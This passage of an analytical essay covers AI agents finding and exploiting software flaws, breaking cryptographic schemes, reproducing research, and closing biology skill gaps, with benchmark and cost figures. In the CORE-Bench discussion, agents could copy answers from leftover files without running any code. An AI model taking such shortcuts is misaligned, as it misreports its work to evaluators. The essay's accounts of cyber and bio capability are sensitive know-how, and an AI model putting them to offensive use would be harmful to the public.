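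A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have picked that run in advance. The average of about $500 per finding is a fairer measure of the cost, and many of the findings were less serious than this flaw.

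Models' ability to write exploits improved more abruptly. In an experiment using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If both models made the same number of attempts at the same cost per attempt, the cost per exploit fell by a factor of about 90. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so not all of these exploits would have worked against a real user.

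In another case, the model built an exploit from already repaired flaws in under a day, at a cost of less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say that such work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. The money saved may be modest, but the user no longer needs to be a skilled researcher. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. The company doesn't say how often such overnight attempts failed.

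Agents are well suited to finding and exploiting software flaws because there are good ways to check the results. Automatic tools can confirm the memory errors that Anthropic concentrated on, and running an exploit shows whether it works. Flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a mistake in the rules for what a customer may see, probably cost more to find.

Outsiders could not check most of the claims in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic withheld their details. It published digital fingerprints of some of its documents, which will let it prove later that it had the documents at the time, but not that their contents were sound.

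### The release to defenders

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could search their own code for flaws before attackers got comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals now has three levels of access.

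By late May, defenders at Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to the company's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical.

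Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and each fix took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company's count for flaws of every severity, reproduced in Openwall (2026), was 97 repaired out of 1,596 disclosed. Many of the reports were recent, so these shares were bound to rise. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

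Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. After five months, Garrity compared the company's claims with its public ledger. The ledger included 2,736 of the 26,153 findings. It listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that serious.

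These discrepancies are a good reason to distrust the headline total. They are little evidence that flaws are still as hard to find as they used to be, because even counting only the 202 repaired flaws, human experts had missed or not got round to all of them. The ledger also suggests that Anthropic's restriction provided less repair time than the number of discoveries implies. Most findings had not reached a maintainer after five months, and by May an OpenAI model was approaching Mythos Preview's results in outside tests.

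### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that doesn't sell AI models, ran those tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025.

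AISI also built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. People gave the model its instructions and access to the network, then let it work alone.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, double the earlier version's rate. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten. A reviewer who tests models only when their names change would have missed Mythos Preview's improvement.

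AISI gives no costs, but it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt that used them all would cost at least $2,500 before any discounts. That is about $8,300 per success if three attempts in ten succeed, and about $4,200 if six in ten do. An expert charging $200 an hour would cost $4,000 for 20 hours, so the model did not yet save money for someone who could hire that expert and mattered more to people who couldn't.

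The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. A real attacker may get only one try before a defender notices, so a 60% success rate is less useful in a real attack than in a test.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. But only six tasks in AISI's set take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer show how much harder a task would have to be for it to fail.

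### HAWK

The clearest case of an agent finding a flaw that expert reviewers missed is in cryptography, in a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Such schemes are used to prove that a message or website is authentic. The flaw was in HAWK's mathematics rather than in its code. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system that an international team designed to resist attacks from future quantum computers. The team had entered it in a US government competition to choose new standards, where it reached the third round after two years and two rounds of expert review.

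Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the promised security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

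The one Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. The researcher's advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and found the attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and made it public on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was no patch gap. If it had been protecting websites and devices, withdrawing it would have meant replacing it in all of them.

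Human experts have also broken candidates late in such competitions. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. So the attack on HAWK doesn't show that the review was careless. HAWK went two years without a successful attack partly because few people had the skill and time to try. A standards body can now run its own $100,000 search before it takes a lack of successful attacks as evidence of security.

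Expertise was still scarce when the results had to be checked. The attack on HAWK can be run from start to finish, so it was easy to confirm that it worked. The same day, Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full cipher is unaffected. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the two results very different in quality. The model found the AES attack in a week, after a researcher had urged it several times not to give up. That attack is far too large to run in full, and two people needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

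### Measured attacks

If agents had already removed this friction for criminals, attacks should be arriving sooner and in greater numbers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises what Google's incident-response company Mandiant saw in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds the figures for earlier years. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* comes from another security company. The measures differ too much to average, but they can be set beside each other:

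| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on Mandiant's data | Mean time from fix to first attack | 63 days in 2018; −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Median time until a flaw joins CISA's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days in 2025 |
| Garrity | Median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |

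Mandiant's average is negative because attackers used so many flaws before a fix existed. Installing fixes faster would not prevent those attacks. Most of the drop in the average had also happened by 2024, before agents could write exploits reliably, so AI can't be the main explanation. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Garrity's data for the first half of 2026 are more useful because they include the first months of Mythos Preview. Attackers had used 23% of the exploited flaws by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. For the rest, the patch gap still mattered, and the fall from 120 to 80 days is bad news. But attackers used only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in previous years. The number of published flaws rose by 45% over the preceding six months, while the number newly known to be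 exploited rose by 10%.

Garrity also traced 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. They had used one of 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped so far.

His evidence fits that conclusion for flaws that defenders find and report. It can't settle how attackers use AI, because criminals who find a flaw with an agent don't disclose that they used one, and those who use an agent to exploit a flaw found by a person don't appear in the count of AI-found flaws. Exploitation also often becomes known only months later. For most of the period, only selected defenders had access to the strongest model, which may partly explain why no wave of attacks appeared.

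Many attackers have easier ways in than exploiting a software flaw. Making flaws easier to exploit changes little for an attacker who can already log in with a valid account. In Rapid7's cases, 44% of intrusions began with a valid account that lacked a second login check, and only 7% began with a software flaw. Mandiant puts the share that began with an exploit at 32%, perhaps because it has different clients.

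### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the end, after a difficult transition. They compare language models with fuzzers, automatic testing tools that people once feared would help attackers but that became a standard part of defence. A software maker can search its code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair protects every user who installs it.

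In a passage quoted in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) on Simon Willison's Weblog, Drew Breunig argues from AISI's results that defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on exploiting them. AISI found that the model it tested kept improving as its token budget grew, up to the limit of the test.

Suppose a program has 24 hidden flaws, and each run of an agent costs $20 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding any given flaw. An attacker pays for 1,000 runs. If the program's maker has already paid for 1,000 runs and repaired what it found, the attacker is still almost certain to find a flaw the maker missed. If the maker pays for 3,000 runs, the attacker's chance falls to about 53%. It falls to about 10% if the maker pays for 5,000 runs, but the maker has then spent $100,000 to guard against a $20,000 attack.

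Defenders can share the cost of finding flaws more easily than attackers can. A hundred companies that depend on the same program could each pay $1,000 toward a $100,000 search, whereas rival criminals have less reason to pool their discoveries. Defenders are worst off when many people use a program but nobody funds it. They would do better if fixes removed whole families of flaws at once, or if formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has certain properties, left fewer flaws to find.

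All of this assumes that users install the fixes. When they don't, defenders' discoveries can make them less safe for a while, since each published fix opens a new patch gap. A browser that updates itself will probably become safer overall, but an old router that its maker no longer supports will not, however many flaws the maker's agents could find.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

Reports that are easy to produce can also hurt defenders when nobody means harm. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, had paid rewards for reported flaws since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, its lead maintainer, ended the programme on 31 January 2026, hoping to reduce what his *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "terror reporting". ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours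 that month.

Writing a plausible security report used to take enough skill that the report was some evidence of a real flaw. AI removed that signal. Mowshowitz lists providing such signals among the uses of friction. A submitter could generate a report in minutes and hope for a payment, while a volunteer had to spend considerable time to find out it was wrong.

Stenberg tried other remedies before ending the payments, as he explained in a talk covered by LWN. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He blames people and their incentives more than AI. Ending the payments removed one such incentive, but it also removed the reward for good work.

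*curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so there was good work to reward. Reports from better models still need checking. When Mythos Preview examined curl, it reported five flaws, and Garrity recounts that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. A project that received five hundred reports of this quality, rather than five, could not manage them.

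Anthropic has responded by promising to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports. Under its revised policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it also includes a proposed fix with a report when its tools can produce one. The policy sets new deadlines for flaws reported from January 2027. Slower reporting reduces the volunteers' workload, but it leaves known flaws unfixed for longer while other people's agents search the same code.

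## Reproducing research, published or withheld

An attacker who writes an exploit by studying a published fix is working out somebody else's discovery from partial evidence. Scientists do much the same when they reproduce another laboratory's result, and AI developers try to stop rivals from reproducing theirs. Some developers publish a paper but withhold the code. Others announce what a model can do without explaining how they trained it, or announce nothing. These practices protect a result only while reproducing the research takes a lot of skilled labour.

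How much labour it takes depends on what the second group has to start from:

| Task | What the second group has | Lever that fails if the task is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The paper, the code and the data | None, because the first group withheld nothing |
| Rebuilding | The paper | Withholding the code |
| Matching | An announcement of the result | Withholding the method |
| Independent discovery | Nothing from the first group | Secrecy about what the first group has achieved |

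### Rerunning published code

Published code is partly withheld in practice if nobody can run it, and attempts to rerun code often fail. A script may call a library that has since changed, or look for a file that exists only on its author's laptop. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) cites failure rates above 50% in some fields, even where the original code and data are available.

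*CORE-Bench* (2024) is the standard test of whether agents can reproduce research. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a short readme file, and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. In 2024, the better of two agents scored 60% at the easiest level.

A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded the cost of running various models on the 45 papers in the hardest test set. The table shows four of these models, all run with an agent program called CORE-Agent. The last column is the cost of the run divided by the number of successes.

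| Model | Papers reproduced, of 45 | Cost of the run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | $73.04 | $4.57 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | $31.76 | $2.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | $4.21 | $0.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | $81.11 | $27.04 |

GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, had the lowest cost per success because it reproduced the easy papers cheaply. It would not have reproduced any of the other 40 papers, however much someone spent on it.

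By June 2026, agents could complete nearly all of the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent got all 39 tasks right on a corrected version, and several others missed only one. On a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, all 12 agents tested scored at least 84%.

Much of the improvement came from the software around the model. GPT-5, which scored 27% with CORE-Agent in 2025, scored 85% on the corrected tasks when Nadgir and colleagues ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap when the tasks were the same, scoring 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with Codex.

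The corrections were needed because the old test had faults that became visible only once agents were good enough to run into them. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some of these tasks, an agent could read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run instead of running anything itself.

### The cost of checking a replication

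A user who asks an agent to rerun a paper usually has no correct answer to check the result against, and the agent's own confidence doesn't help. In repeated trials of five agents, 93% of runs were correct, but the agents put their chance of being right at 32% on average. They were no better than random guessing at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

A user has no quick way to decide which answers to check. Suppose an agent reruns 100 papers and gets seven wrong, and a person needs half an hour to check each paper. Checking all 100 takes 50 hours, or about seven hours per mistake found. Some mistakes are obvious because the agent runs out of time or gives up. But in about a third of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, the agent had calculated the wrong thing, which looks the same as success until someone reads the work.

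They also ran a small randomised trial with people, using 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Working with an agent roughly halved the time a person needed. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone had not finished by the three-hour limit, while everyone with an agent had.

These results probably overstate agents' ability somewhat. CORE-Bench took its papers from Code Ocean, a website that hosts runnable research code, so it left out the worst cases. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) introduced faults into five social science studies that had run correctly, then compared how well the faults were repaired by agents that could edit and rerun the files and by models that only answered prompts. They concluded that agents can meaningfully reduce the manual labour. But the researchers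 knew that a working version of each study existed, and someone repairing a stranger's code can't be sure of that.

### Rebuilding from the paper alone

If researchers publish a paper but withhold the code, a rival has to write its own. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this for AI research. Agents had to write all the code from scratch and run the experiments for 20 papers from the 2024 machine learning conference ICML. Each paper's authors helped divide the work into separately graded parts, an average of about 416 per paper.

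The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% in April 2025. This score is an average of partial credit, so it doesn't mean the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. Starace and colleagues recruited people with machine learning PhDs to attempt some of the papers, and no model outperformed them.

The score is now mostly of historical interest. Within a year, agents were writing a working C compiler from tests, which also requires building a large program without the original code. A research paper is a worse starting point than a test suite, though, because it may leave out a setting that its authors thought too obvious to mention. The agent then has to guess the setting and rerun the experiment.

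Running the experiments is also the part that takes the most time and computing power. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that the full PaperBench takes so much of both that its makers offer a lighter version, which grades the code without running it. A good score on the lighter version means that the code looks right to a language model judge, but a rival who wants the result also has to run the experiments.

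Withholding data makes a result harder to reproduce than withholding code does. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has 39 tasks in which an agent must obtain new data and use it to test a claim from social or behavioural science. An agent can rewrite a missing program in an afternoon, but if the data came from interviewing two thousand people, someone may have to interview two thousand more. AI developers who withhold their training data make their results harder to reproduce in a similar way.

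### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody can build a benchmark from results that only one laboratory knows, so the evidence on matching and independent discovery comes from individual cases. The value of each case as evidence depends on what the later group already knew.

In October 2026, two companies' models separately refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains that the puzzle has a number of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that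 even the best method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero. Refuting this required a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of such a method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, that would cost $1,750, not counting what the model read or any failed attempts. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's paper followed a day later. OpenAI published both the manuscript and a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026).

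Claude reached the result ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have worked from the published proof. Anthropic calls the two discoveries independent and concurrent. A few outsiders knew of OpenAI's result before the release. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand and check it, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI didn't ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if Anthropic had heard a rumour, it would have learned little more than that the problem was worth trying.

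This is good evidence that keeping an achievement secret gives little advantage when a rival has a comparable model and the same target. If OpenAI had told nobody, it would have stayed ahead for days at most. However, the hypothesis was famous, so any laboratory with a strong new model would think of trying it. A useful trick for training models isn't on a public list of open problems, so a rival may not know to look for it.

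A third group had the full proof to work from. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release, even though Impagliazzo had called the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable and the experts had to rewrite it before publication. The proof's difficulty therefore protected it for less than a week.

OpenAI's algorithm won't help anyone solve puzzles faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

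### RSA-260 and RSA-896

The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger number. In 1991, the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. The challenge numbers include RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, and RSA-896, which is named for its 896 binary digits and has 270 decimal digits.

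On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260. Anyone could check it by division, but outsiders did not know his method for another six days. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported Lu's claim to have used "good old paper and pencil" and wrote that the feat had seemingly not involved AI. Lu's technical description, which appeared on 9 September, showed that it had. According to kjfriedo's summary in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a well-known algorithm and free software, and Cognition's agent, Devin, helped him move the heavy calculations to graphics chips (GPUs) and tune them. The longest stage then cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best publicly known method, according to the same summary.

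Then on 19 September, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that he had factored the larger number with Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, gives the time and computing power:

| | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 4,900 GPU-days | About 30 GPU-years, or 11,000 GPU-days |
| Time taken | About two weeks for the main computation | Ten days |
| Starting point | Public algorithm and free software | Existing factoring software |
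| Agent | Devin | Claude |

Weis's post doesn't mention his method or what he took from Lu. Lu published his description ten days before 19 September, so Weis may have used it. He may also have started from the announcement alone, since the algorithm and the software had been public for years. In either case, keeping the method secret would probably have gained Lu little, because his contribution was engineering, which an agent could repeat.

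Computing power was harder to get. Using thirty GPU-years in ten days takes about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. At the rate implied by Lu's estimate of $414,000 for RSA-260, they would have cost about $925,000. Weis works at Anthropic, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle GPUs. A hobbyist with the same model and idea would have had working software but not enough GPUs to run it.

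The RSA keys that protect real websites are also far out of reach. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that RSA-2048, a common key size, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, so a tenfold gain from better engineering would make little difference.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can blow up. Smithsonian Magazine describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti.

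By OpenAI's account, the work began on 1 September (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026), and about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement.

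What OpenAI knew therefore remains in dispute, so the case is weak evidence of independent discovery. It better illustrates how little information a rival may need. Suppose a problem has 20 plausible approaches and trying each one properly takes 10,000 agents 88 hours. A group with no information might have to try all 20. A group that had heard in conversation which one was going well could start there and avoid up to 95% of the work without seeing any of the proof. People have always leaked hints like that, but a hint used to be worth much less to anyone who couldn't have a team of specialists pursue it for a year.

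Axios describes the dispute's underlying question as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' products for unpublished work. Willison asks whether, if he used ChatGPT to solve part of a Millennium Prize problem, his work could influence the training of a later model that helped someone else finish first. Researchers who want both secrecy and the best agents have to trust the agents' owner, who may be a competitor.

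### Secret training methods

AI companies keep their training methods secret mainly to stay ahead, but the secrecy also slows the spread of dangerous capabilities. If agents can reproduce a rival's mathematics in days, it is unclear how long these secrets will last.

Withheld training methods probably won't stay secret for as long as they used to, but they are harder to reproduce than a proof or a factorisation. Lean can check a proof, and anyone can check a factor by division, but the only sure way to check a training method is to train a model with it. In the cost formula for an agent's work, both the attempt and the check are therefore expensive, and cheap labour doesn't reduce the cost of the chips and electricity they need.

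There is still little public evidence on how well agents can reproduce or improve small training runs. PaperBench comes closest to a direct test of reproduction, because its agents had to run the machine learning experiments as well as write the code, but its published result is from early 2025. METR's study of Anthropic is only indirect evidence on improvement, because it measured the overall progress of people and agents working together. Lu's tenfold saving is a clearer measure of how much agents can help an engineer improve a long GPU computation, although that computation factored a number rather than training a model.

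Agents make it cheap to list ideas for how a model was built and test them on small models, but they don't make full-size training runs cheap. In an invented example, a developer announces a much better model, and a rival's agents list 200 ideas for how it was done, one of them correct. Testing each idea on a small model costs $2,000, or $400,000 for all of them. If the tests pass the correct idea and 5% of the wrong ones, about 11 candidates remain. At $50 million per full-size training run, trying all 11 would cost $550 million, and a rival that can afford only one run has a 9% chance of picking the correct idea.

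In practice, the rival would also test ideas on medium-sized models, which would narrow the list but cost more as the models got larger. It might combine several ideas in a single run, or find a different method that works as well. But some methods help small models and do nothing for large ones, or the reverse, and finding out which ones is expensive.

The mathematical cases needed far less computing. Running 50,000 chips for three months uses 12,500 GPU-years, over 400 times as much as Weis used for RSA-896. Only a few organisations can do this, and they already employ experts who could try to work out the secret without agents. Agents shorten the search for these organisations, but nobody else can afford the computing.

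The least secure secrets are improvements that a small experiment can confirm, such as a faster kernel or a better way to filter data. A developer should expect rivals to find these on their own within months and shouldn't build a safety plan around keeping them. Secrets that only show their value at full scale should last longer. Records of failed experiments should too, since a company that has spent $50 million learning that an idea doesn't work has an advantage over one that hasn't. Keeping methods secret doesn't protect against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs without needing to know the original method.

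A leak is most troublesome when the secret is a method that saves computing power. Each full-size run then needs less computing power, which leaves all the other secrets less protected too.

### Unreported failures and borrowed numbers

These cases may prove little, because people announce replications that work and seldom mention the rest. If 50 groups had used agents to try to reproduce other laboratories' unpublished results this autumn and 47 had failed, the public record would contain three successes and look much as it does now. Benchmarks are less prone to this bias because their makers choose the tasks in advance and count every failure, but they cover only published results.

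The objection applies strongly to any estimate of how often agents succeed, but less to the claim that a particular secret is unsafe. Withholding a method works only if every capable rival fails to reproduce it, so even a low success rate, such as three out of 50, would be enough to defeat the secrecy.

A matching number can also be misleading. In the old version of CORE-Bench, an agent could copy the right answer from a leftover file without finding out whether the code worked. A rival company that matches a benchmark score may likewise have tuned its model to the test and still be far behind on other tasks. An announced match is therefore weaker evidence of a rival's ability than a match on tasks the rival had not seen.

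Even a real match doesn't require understanding. Anthropic's refutation of the hypothesis is labelled "Human understanding: some parts" on the site that hosts it. 许 reports that OpenAI's group still plans to produce a version people can read in full, with a virtual review by the end of the year and a meeting in 2027. Lean verifies only the statement that someone typed into it, so a person has to confirm that this is the intended theorem. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's proof and found that the statement was correct and that its bound, though weaker than the paper's, still refutes the hypothesis. STOC, a leading conference in the field, now asks for a video of an author explaining each paper, according to its committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*.

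This gap between having a result and understanding it is a serious problem for science. It offers less reassurance to anyone who relies on secrecy, because a company can sell a model, and a government can use one, without knowing why the training worked. Understanding becomes necessary when the copied method stops working at a larger size, or when the model behaves badly and someone has to find out why. A group that built a powerful model by copying may be least prepared to explain its bad behavior.

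## Laboratory and manufacturing skills that are not written down

A language model can produce a proof or a faster kernel without anyone doing physical work, but laboratory and factory work requires manual skills, many of which people learn by watching someone who already has them. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and have not fully written down. It includes small habits that published methods leave out because everyone in the original laboratory does them without thinking.

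Controls on dangerous biological and chemical work have relied on this kind of skill. Governments restrict some ingredients and equipment, but journals publish many of the methods. Publishing them has seemed tolerable partly because few readers could make them work, and the same reasoning has reassured people about chatbots. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that AI makes a large difference if the hard part is finding information, but a smaller one if it is physical work that depends on feel, judgment and years of practice.

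### How hard the skills are to acquire

An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that the barrier is real. Anyone following a written procedure in a new laboratory has to adapt it, because the water, equipment, supplies and local expertise differ from those where it was written. Step-by-step advice from a model doesn't remove this difficulty, because the model has only the information about the new laboratory that the user thinks to provide.

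The opposing case is that people can learn the skills, pay others for them or choose simpler work that needs fewer of them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term lumps together skills that take very different times to learn. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and give these estimates:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
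| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience estimated these times, but nobody measured them. The shorter estimates are easy to believe. Jia and colleagues point out that about 131,500 people earned degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, and that even high-school students learn basic skills quickly. But most of those people had a teacher and a working laboratory, which someone acting alone and in secret would lack.

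Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical work to build a bomb. One success shows that the work is possible, but not how often such people fail.

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. The Georgetown argument is about adapting a procedure, while Jia and colleagues mostly discuss basic competence. AI could have its largest effect on the skills that take people longest to learn, because experts can put at least some of their judgment into words. A beginner who could get that judgment from a model would still need to practice, but for weeks rather than years. The size of this effect depends heavily on how good the models' judgment is.

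### Written tests of laboratory judgment

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 troubleshooting questions that virology experts wrote and reviewed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that 172 of them require images. Experts score about 22%. A co-author of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026).

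Models also raise the scores of people who know little biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5% on the virology test with only the internet and 28% when they also had models, which is above the experts' average. Across all the tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

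These tests have become less useful for comparing new models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology test in April, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card, so Anthropic's best score barely changed over the summer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer measure progress, though models were still improving on the hardest ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed results compared with earlier models and no distinct step change.

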